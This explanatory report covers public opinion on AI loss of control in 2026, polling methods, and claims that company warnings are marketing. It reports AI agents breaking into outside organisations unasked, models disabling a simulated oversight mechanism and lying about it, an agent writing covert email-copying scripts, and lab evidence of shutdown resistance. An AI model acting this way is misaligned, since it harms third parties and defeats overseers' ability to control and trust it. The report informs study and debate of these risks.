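# Public views on losing control of AI, and how company interests shape the debate

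## What loss of control means and how it entered public debate

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. The idea is much older than the technology. Samuel Butler toyed with it in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and Alan Turing (who cited Butler), I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener discussed it in the early years of computing. It became headline news in 2026, after AI systems under test at two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into the computers of outside organisations. By the autumn, the heads of both companies were asking for limits on the technology they sell.

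### What the term covers

The closest thing to an agreed definition comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies. It defines loss of control as a situation where one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control ...". General-purpose systems are those, like ChatGPT, that can do many kinds of task. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had "no clear path to regaining control" instead of the last clause. The newer wording distinguishes a loss that people could reverse at great cost from one they could never reverse. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond to such emergencies, bases its whole classification on that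 difference.

Other bodies define loss of control more broadly. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no condition about how hard recovery would be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades the problem by severity and reserves its fifth level for cases where corrective measures no longer work. The term therefore covers everything from a partial, recoverable loss, such as a company losing control of some of its own machines for a few days, to a complete and permanent one. Even a permanent loss need not kill anyone, since people might live on in a world they no longer run.

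Pollsters often ask whether AI will "end humanity", which differs from asking about loss of control. The question leaves out cases of lost control that people survive or reverse. It also covers other dangers, so a respondent who says yes may be thinking of terrorists who design a plague with a chatbot's help.

The plague would be misuse, which is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. That was misuse, because the hackers chose the targets. The test incidents of 2026 were different, because nobody had asked the AI systems to attack the organisations they broke into. Misuse and loss of control can also overlap. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could deliberately instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice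 or from a belief that AI ought to be free of it.

Ordinary malfunction is more closely related to loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues cover both in the same chapter. When a chatbot invents a legal precedent, the mistake can be expensive, but the lawyer can check the citation and stop using the chatbot. Loss of control in their sense requires a system capable enough to get around the people who would correct it. News reports often say that an AI has "gone rogue", which The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) explains as taking action beyond the task it was given, but much of the behaviour that fits this description ends when somebody notices it.

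Job loss is easier to separate from loss of control, because an employer who replaces clerks with software still directs the software. A slower process lies between the two, in which officials and managers rely on AI for more and more decisions until they can no longer do without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts this passive ceding of control as loss of control, alongside cases where AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to contain them. Bengio and colleagues discuss only the active kind. A person who tells a pollster that humans may lose control of AI could mean either kind.

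Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions that would all have to hold for active loss of control. An AI system would need abilities that could defeat oversight, such as planning over long periods, deceiving people and copying itself to other machines. It would also need a tendency to use those abilities against human wishes. Finally, someone would have to deploy it with the access and permissions to do damage.

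The second condition, the least intuitive, could come about through misalignment, meaning that a system ends up with goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal its trainers didn't intend, and its earlier performance had not revealed this. In a later laboratory test, researchers told more capable models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some models switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so.

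Cost affects the third condition. Limits on what an AI system may access are expensive and slow to build, and Bengio and colleagues warn that businesses deploying these systems may face pressure to spend less on those limits.

### Who is giving the warnings

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. It earns money from AI mainly by charging for access. Consumers buy subscriptions, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists at $20 and $200 a month above a free tier. Heavier users pay by the token, a small unit of text. By Parekh's figures, a 36-hour research task using 31 million tokens would cost about $1,250 at the highest list prices. Developers also have enormous costs, and Michael Serazio, a media scholar at Boston College, calls the business model still speculative in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy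 sales pitch* (2026). They therefore need investors as well as customers. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), which calls it the largest share offering in history.

Senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic have told the public that humans could lose control of the AI their companies are building, even though such companies would seem to have every reason to reassure people. These warnings may frighten customers and lead to regulation, but they may also make the product seem more powerful. An outsider cannot easily tell which effect the speaker expects, or whether the speaker was thinking about sales at all.

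### From the open letter to the White House accord

The current debate took shape in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments", Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for an immediate moratorium on more powerful systems. Later that year, several hundred AI researchers signed a statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction and, as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes, does not explicitly mention loss of control.

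Governments took up the issue in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, where they listed issues of control among the risks of the most advanced AI and started the series of reports that Bengio chairs. Those reports treated the danger as hypothetical. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI systems showed only early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, not the level it would require.

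In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems only on 19 July. OpenAI described the attack as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve a cybersecurity test. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. The Tribune's *TechTonic* reports that those organisations had not known about the break-ins.

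Whether these events count as loss of control depends on the definition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is sure that they do. He told a conference in November that OpenAI had lost "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure to the agents. The events fall short of the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI regained control at little cost. They are best described as a partial and recoverable loss of control. The report also said that agents still lacked the capacity for the sustained autonomous operation that a serious loss of control would require. That judgement now looks dated, because five months later a group of agents spent about two and a half days carrying out an attack that nobody had ordered.

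Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September. He wrote on X that the two companies were racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%.

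Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he feared this could happen too fast for people to understand the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He conceded that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

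His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step and said he was not proposing to stop training models. He acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier warnings had led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they govern instead of the public.

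Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly endorsed the call within hours. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that on 14 September he described two ways AI could go very badly: people might lose control of the future to AI, or power might become concentrated in a single person or company. The debate had spread beyond specialists by the time of a Reuters/Ipsos poll later that month, in which 69% of Americans said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

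The White House responded with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The accord did not change Washington's position on the speed of AI development. Trump has resisted tighter regulation, arguing that a slowdown could help Chinese firms. On 4 October, he named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, and the first duty he gave it was to keep America in the lead. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according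 to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

On 18 November OpenAI reported that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. The following week the news site Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most capable unreleased models were safe to sell.

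On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had put off training its next model until January at the earliest, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Neither company offered to stop developing AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes continuing to build smarter AI as imperative. Anthropic made its announcement eleven days after its shares began trading, and a reader could take that timing as proof of good faith or as a reason for suspicion.

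People who follow the debate hold three views of how commercial interests affect it. The first is that companies exaggerate the danger, because a machine that could wipe out civilisation must be powerful enough to be worth paying for. The second is that people such as Hubinger sincerely believe their warnings that AI could kill everyone. The third is that business pressure leads companies to play the danger down. This was part of Coxon's complaint in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), which reports him saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were downplaying the potential power of what they were building.

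## What the public believes about AI escaping human control

Most Americans say they worry that AI could threaten human survival. Far fewer think AI will probably end humanity, and very few rank AI among their most important political issues. News outlets often report one of these findings as if it were the public's whole view, so it helps to know what each pollster asked.

Pollsters rarely ask about loss of control in those words. CBS News and the polling firm YouGov came close when they interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026, days after Amodei called for a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which made respondents choose between these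 two fears, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The 33% understates how many people fear AI acting alone, because anyone who fears both but fears human users more counts towards the 52%.

A slower loss of control seems to worry more people than extinction does. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Those respondents worried about decision-making may have been thinking of the passive ceding of control that the Singapore Consensus describes, or equally of a teenager who can't write an essay without a chatbot. The poll also found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking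 secure computer systems, which could mean criminals using a chatbot or agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

### Why 27%, 63% and 73% can all be right

Three poll results from 2026 appear to contradict each other. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll by the magazine The Argument in which 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. In September, a poll by the research firm Public First for Politico found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Later that month, a Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

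A Reuters/Ipsos poll also found 73%, but on a different question: that share worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times. YouGov asked the oldest of the extinction questions covered here, polling more than 20,000 people in April 2023 (wording in YouGov, 2023) and repeating the question that November (YouGov, 2023).

| Poll and dates | US sample | Question (in paraphrase, apart from words in quotation marks) | Result | Source |
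|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 19% very, 27% somewhat concerned | YouGov |
| YouGov, 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | Same question | 18% very, 25% somewhat concerned | YouGov |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | Jain |
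| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Express Tribune |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do | CBS News |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults, online | Do you worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm? | 73% do | The Straits Times |
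| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults, probability panel | How high is the risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI? | 33% high | The Pulse of NH |

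One person could give all three of the answers that seem to conflict. A voter who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate would put the chance of extinction within a decade a little above 10%. She would tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely, but she could still call it at least a moderate risk, and she would surely be concerned about it.

A headline figure also depends on which answers the pollster or journalist counts. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* gives the rest of Politico's results: 15% saw a very small risk, 7% saw none and 15% could not answer. Counting only those who said "significant" or "almost certain" gives 37%. Adding those who saw a moderate risk gives the published 63%, and adding those who saw a very small risk gives 78%. Politico wrote that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll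 Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Taken literally, that sentence would also cover the people who saw a very small risk.

Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten", is easier to agree with than YouGov's "will cause the end of". The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that ran its own poll in reply to YouGov's, pointed out that people may interpret it as a question about how likely the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Some people also readily say they are concerned. In YouGov's follow-up survey that April, which asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, 25% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion.

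The time horizon makes an even larger difference. In April 2023, YouGov asked how likely AI was to end humanity, without setting a deadline, and 44% said at least somewhat likely. The same month, Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods and estimated that 22% of adults thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. Some respondents who were given no deadline may have been thinking of the very distant future.

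Other wording changes matter much less. Critics complained that YouGov's first poll had primed people by mentioning the open letter's warning before asking about extinction, so YouGov asked again with the order changed and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned. YouGov also tried three versions of a question about pausing AI development, including one that gave critics' arguments against a pause, and support for a pause stayed between 57% and 61%.

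The polls also differ in date and population. The Argument finished its interviews more than five weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and it polled only registered voters, who are older on average than the adult population. In 2023, 60% of adults under 30 told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and older.

Polls that set a stricter threshold produced results within ten points of each other: 27% in The Argument's June poll, 37% in Politico's September poll (those who called the risk significant or almost certain), and 33% in ABC's October poll. About a third of Americans seem to regard extinction by AI as a serious prospect, while about three-quarters say the possibility concerns them.

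### How pollsters choose whom to ask

Pollsters draw a probability sample at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. Ipsos used a panel chosen this way for the ABC poll. Members of an opt-in panel volunteered to take surveys. YouGov corrects for this by drawing a random sample of Americans from a large government survey and then looking for panel members who resemble them in age, sex, race, education and other traits. It then weights the answers so that members of under-represented groups count for more.

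Matching and weighting work only for characteristics the pollster measures. People who volunteer for online surveys may use AI more or less than everyone else, and AI use is correlated with opinions about it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed a probability panel in June and July, found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country over ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. An online panel with too few non-users would make the public look more hopeful than it is. On extinction, the same panel could make the public look more worried than it is, since YouGov found in 2023 that 63% of frequent users were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it.

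Weighting also makes a sample less precise. A simple random sample of 1,320 people, the size of Annenberg's, would have a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. Annenberg reports 3.48 because some respondents count for more than others. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, which was 1.67 here, and multiply the margin by its square root, about 1.29. Even the larger margin covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for any differences between volunteers and other people, or for any problem with using the word "concerned".

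The type of panel probably doesn't explain the large gaps between the headline figures. Politico's online sample and ABC's probability panel, polled a month apart, gave broadly similar results on fairly strict questions. But Politico's figure ranges from 37% to 78% depending on which answers it includes.

### How opinion has changed since 2023

Our World in Data, a site that publishes long-run statistics, notes that comparable opinion data on AI over many years is rare. YouGov's question about human extinction is one of the few that covers the period since ChatGPT's release, and it does not show a steady rise in concern. In April 2023, 46% of respondents were concerned, compared with 43% that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for almost the same question in a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. By March 2026, YouGov had asked a broader version,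 about whether "a technology" would end the human race, and found that 41% were concerned.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

The partisan gap is fairly new. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, Republicans (6%) were slightly more likely than Democrats (3%) to name AI as the likeliest cause of human extinction. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies decision-making, gathered data in October 2025 and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Demographic characteristics together explained only 8% of the differences between people. A year later, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans told ABC's pollsters that the risk of extinction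 was high. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Views in the two parties still overlap a great deal. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down Politico's results by 2024 vote, and 17% of each camp thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. The camps differed mostly in how many people called the risk significant, with 26% on the left and 17% on the right. CBS News also found that views on AI did not closely follow partisanship.

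President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and his supporters may be basing their views on his. But conservatives were about as worried in September 2026 as in 2023, so he can hardly have persuaded many of them to stop worrying. At most, he may have kept their worry from rising as it did among liberals.

### How much the September news mattered

Within three weeks in September, Coxon resigned, Amodei called for a slowdown and pollsters released a series of polls. The evidence that public opinion changed suddenly in response to the news is weaker than the timing suggests.

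Americans were uneasy about AI well before September. In May, 71% told the Economist/YouGov poll that AI development was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026). But general pessimism about AI was not growing during the first half of the year. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both February–March and June–July, which makes its survey a good test of change. The share of its full samples who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The second round ended on 19 July, before OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

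Some measures of public concern about AI barely moved after the September warnings. Reuters/Ipsos found 39% saying that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, a change that could be sampling error. Quinnipiac found 53% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll. These results don't rule out a rise in fear of extinction, the subject of the warnings, because people could come to fear extinction more without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily lives.

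The jump among liberals is the best evidence for such a rise, but its timing is uncertain. In an early 2026 YouGov poll, 46% of Democrats were concerned that "a technology" would end humanity. The question was not specific to AI, and not all Democrats are liberals, but the comparison suggests that much of the increase came after March. The July break-ins and the September warnings could explain it equally well.

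In mid-October, after the first burst of coverage had passed, a third of Americans still told ABC's pollsters that there was a high risk of extinction, so serious worry had not vanished within a month. But without a result for the same question from before September, the poll can't show how much of that worry was new.

British opinion seems to have moved in the same direction. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links the trend to that week's series of warnings. The American percentages don't show how people in the EU or China would answer the same questions. American respondents were judging companies from their own country, shortly before an election in which AI was an issue.

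### Worry without priority

People can sincerely worry about an issue and still give it almost no weight when deciding how to vote. Researchers use the term "salience" for how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

Jain adds that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. Since 27% thought extinction likely, only about 2% of voters both thought so and ranked AI as a top issue. Most of the 6% who put AI near the top therefore did not think extinction was likely, and were presumably concerned about something else, such as jobs.

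The magazine's headline, that these voters "don't care", goes too far. The pollsters let people choose two issues, and someone struggling with rent may choose the economy and healthcare while still caring a good deal about AI. People may also leave out a danger because they don't think their vote could affect it.

AI ranked low as an extinction risk in 2023, too. When Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war. Only 4% chose AI, which came last of the five named causes, behind a pandemic at 8%. When YouGov let people express concern about as many causes as they liked, AI came fifth of nine, well behind nuclear weapons and world war at 66% each. Both polls predate the events of 2026, and AI might well rank higher today.

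Rethink Priorities also asked people how much they worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives, and estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all. People who expected AI to do more harm than good overall were especially likely to worry, while expecting extinction was less strongly linked to worry. The researchers suggested that job loss and other social harms may be easier to imagine than extinction, even for people who believe extinction could happen.

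Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) is an interview about an annual survey of fears by Chapman University in California. In spring 2026, AI entered the top ten for the first time. Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third, and fear of it hurting the economy ranked seventh. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year.

Worry about jobs seems to be driving much of the increase in concern about AI. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of respondents expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. McClain and Park (2026) report in the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. Concern is growing among young adults, who worry about jobs.

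Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, have an even more visible effect on local politics. Annenberg found that opposition to new ones in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while views of AI's impact on the country stayed flat. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* describes AI and data centres as important topics in the autumn's campaigns, including the races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. Many of the voters who made AI an election issue may therefore have been thinking about local data centres.

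Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's results with Jain, feared that only a crisis would make AI matter more to voters. Jain compared the situation with abortion, arguing that polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* didn't show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans because people had not yet experienced it. The Argument's 6% figure predates the summer's break-ins and may already be too low.

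### What people know about AI

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) tested 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 on what AI could already do. The firm ran the survey for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Many people knew that AI could recommend films and translate text. On two of the abilities that matter most for loss of control, just under half knew that AI could deceive humans, and even fewer knew that it could act to prevent people from shutting it down.

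Whether AI could resist shutdown was debatable in 2025 because the evidence came from laboratory tests. Respondents who said it couldn't yet do so may not have known about the research, or may have thought that a staged experiment didn't count.

Bryson Gillette sorted people by how many of the 16 questions they answered correctly. About a quarter scored 12 or more, 61% between 8 and 11, and the rest lower. High scorers were more worried. 77% of them said the danger of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of low scorers. The figures for possible human extinction were 79% and 48%.

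The survey can't establish that people become more worried as they learn more about AI, though campaigners might read it that way. Bryson Gillette's scoring of the test may also exaggerate the link between knowledge and worry. Many of the correct answers were that AI already had some ability, so people inclined to think of AI as powerful would tend both to score well and to find it dangerous. The test did include a few things AI could not do, such as feel genuine emotions, and people who said yes to everything would have got those wrong. High scorers were also more likely to have a degree and a higher income.

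Using AI or considering oneself an expert on it is different from scoring well on a test. In the same survey, frequent users, technology workers and self-described experts supported regulation but were more open to letting companies decide how to develop AI. Chapman's researchers also found that heavy users worried less. In 2023, however, YouGov found that frequent users were more concerned about extinction. This may be because early ChatGPT users were an unusual group, or because people who fear AI less in general may not fear extinction less.

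The Future of Life Institute has a stake in these results, since it campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Before asking about superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette told respondents that many AI researchers believed it could follow expert-level AI "within months or even weeks" and that critics warned of extreme risks. The description also mentioned enormous benefits, and majorities agreed that several of these were good reasons to build it. Still, the description could have swayed people who had never considered the subject, and the answers may reflect opinions formed on the spot.

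A sponsor's interest is a reason to read a survey's questions closely, but it doesn't always make the results more alarming. Rethink Priorities wrote that its results could inform advocacy on reducing AI risk, yet it found less worry about extinction than YouGov, a commercial pollster, did. AI companies such as Anthropic have a stake in their own surveys because they sell the product respondents are judging. News organisations also benefit when the polls they commission produce striking results.

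### Trust in the companies and their leaders

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 45% had no trust in them, another 29% had little, and only 3% had a lot. Gallup's measure of trust fell over the past year even among Republicans, the most trusting political group, from 41% to 35%.

People also doubt that the companies can police themselves. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down. When it offered four options on the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted to stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. But CBS News found that most Americans think the United States must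 develop AI faster than China. Americans seem to want both speed and safety, and respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll had to choose one.

Many Americans also distrust politicians on this issue. In ABC's poll, two-thirds said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, but 49% trusted neither party to handle it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, people who wanted guidance on AI safety trusted university researchers most. One person in five trusted nobody for guidance. When respondents were asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, technology companies came fourth, behind scientific organisations and government regulators, among others.

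Politico's poll suggests that many people don't dismiss AI leaders' warnings, even though trust in those leaders is low. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% said the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products look more powerful or important. Someone can consistently think that Amodei honestly fears what he is building and that he is the wrong person to be in charge of it. Some scholars and critics of the industry also see the warnings as marketing.

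## The case that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies

Critics who say that AI companies profit from warning about catastrophe usually make one or more of three claims. Each could be true even if the others were false, so each needs its own evidence.

- The advertising claim: talk of danger makes AI seem powerful, which attracts customers and investors.
- The capture claim: fear of catastrophe leads to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.
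- The distraction hypothesis: attention to extinction reduces attention to the harms AI does now.

The critics also disagree about whether the people giving the warnings believe them.

### Danger as a sign of power

According to the claim that warnings work as advertising, AI developers need investors to believe that the technology will become extraordinarily powerful. Simply boasting about a product invites scepticism, whereas warning that it might wipe out humanity implies even greater power and seems to go against the company's own interest. The company benefits financially if the impression of power attracts more money than the fear drives away.

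Serazio jokes that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can "surely handle some work emails". But customers need software to be reliable as well as powerful. In November, OpenAI reported an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email. That agent was capable enough to handle work emails, but few offices would want to use it.

The companies' adverts suggest that they don't expect danger to appeal to households. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The adverts he cites offer help with tasks such as organising a book club and writing a child's fan letter. If warnings of catastrophe help to sell AI, they probably appeal more to investors than to households.

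An opinion piece in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, argues that too few uses of AI have produced quick returns, so companies preparing to sell shares need other stories about what the technology can do. Its author, who has written a book on persuasion, says that people pay more attention to bad news than to good, and that a story about agents attacking another company makes those agents seem capable. The author adds that companies that admit their products' faults look unusually responsible, and can then claim to be the best people to protect everyone from AI. The piece also argues that the share sales are safe because nobody blames any particular company, but headlines about the Hugging Face break-in named OpenAI, and Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic by name.

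Fear might also motivate investors more directly. Someone who expects AI to replace most workers could buy shares in AI companies as insurance against losing their salary. Those shares wouldn't protect them against extinction, so by this reasoning warnings about job losses should raise more money than warnings about extinction.

In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson cites GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as a precedent. She writes that OpenAI said in 2019 that the model was too dangerous for general release but later released it anyway, and that the only result was more curiosity about the company's work. Olson also cites research going back to the 1940s which found that admitting an argument's weaknesses can make it more persuasive, especially to a sceptical audience. Both points are weak evidence that the warnings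 are marketing, because an honest but over-cautious company would also have raised a false alarm about GPT-2, and telling people that a product might kill them goes well beyond admitting a weakness.

Olson wrote in April 2026 that executives now preferred to talk about jobs and cybersecurity rather than warn about human survival. By September the older warnings had returned. People who see them as advertising could cite Anthropic's share sale, then two months away, while people who take them at face value could cite the Hugging Face break-in.

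Competitors make the accusation too. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model was so good at finding flaws in software that it would give access only to selected organisations. Altman called this fear-based marketing, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared the company to someone who has built a bomb and announces that "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". The danger was mainly misuse by hackers, not loss of control, but the sales logic would be the same. Altman's criticism is less credible because he sells a rival product and had himself said in 2023 that "we face existential risk". Five months later, he reportedly endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

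### What criti-hype means

Critics of these warnings often call them criti-hype, a word that originally described a mistake made by critics. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced it in his 2021 essay "You're Doing It Wrong", the subject of the Vice podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. Vinsel was complaining about writers who accept a company's inflated claims about its technology but present them as threats instead of promises. These writers repeat the company's main selling point while believing they are attacking the company.

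Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* repeats an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks Meta, Facebook's owner, for telling investors that it is developing what amounts to a "mind-control ray" for making people buy things. A critic who warns that Facebook controls people's minds helps Meta make that pitch. According to the Mint article, something similar happened in 2018, when the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the use of Facebook data to influence American voters, made Facebook look like the ultimate advertising platform.

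By 2026 some writers were using "criti-hype" for something companies do. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for a British campaign group, defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Jones applies the word to companies that exaggerate as a sales technique, whereas Vinsel applied it to outsiders who trust the company too much and may have nothing to gain.

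In both senses, a warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates what the technology can do, so anyone who uses the word has already made a judgement about the risk. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make that judgement openly in their book *The AI Con*. According to the publisher's description, their answer to whether AI will take over the world is a plain no. It calls such fears symptoms of the hype that companies use to justify taking people's data and replacing meaningful work with worse jobs.

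Jones disagrees with them about the danger. He calls the existential threat "very real", including the threat of rogue AI that builds biological weapons or attacks critical infrastructure. He complains that executives who keep exaggerating make it harder for the public to take serious risks seriously. A person can therefore think both that companies use fear to promote themselves and that AI could do terrible damage.

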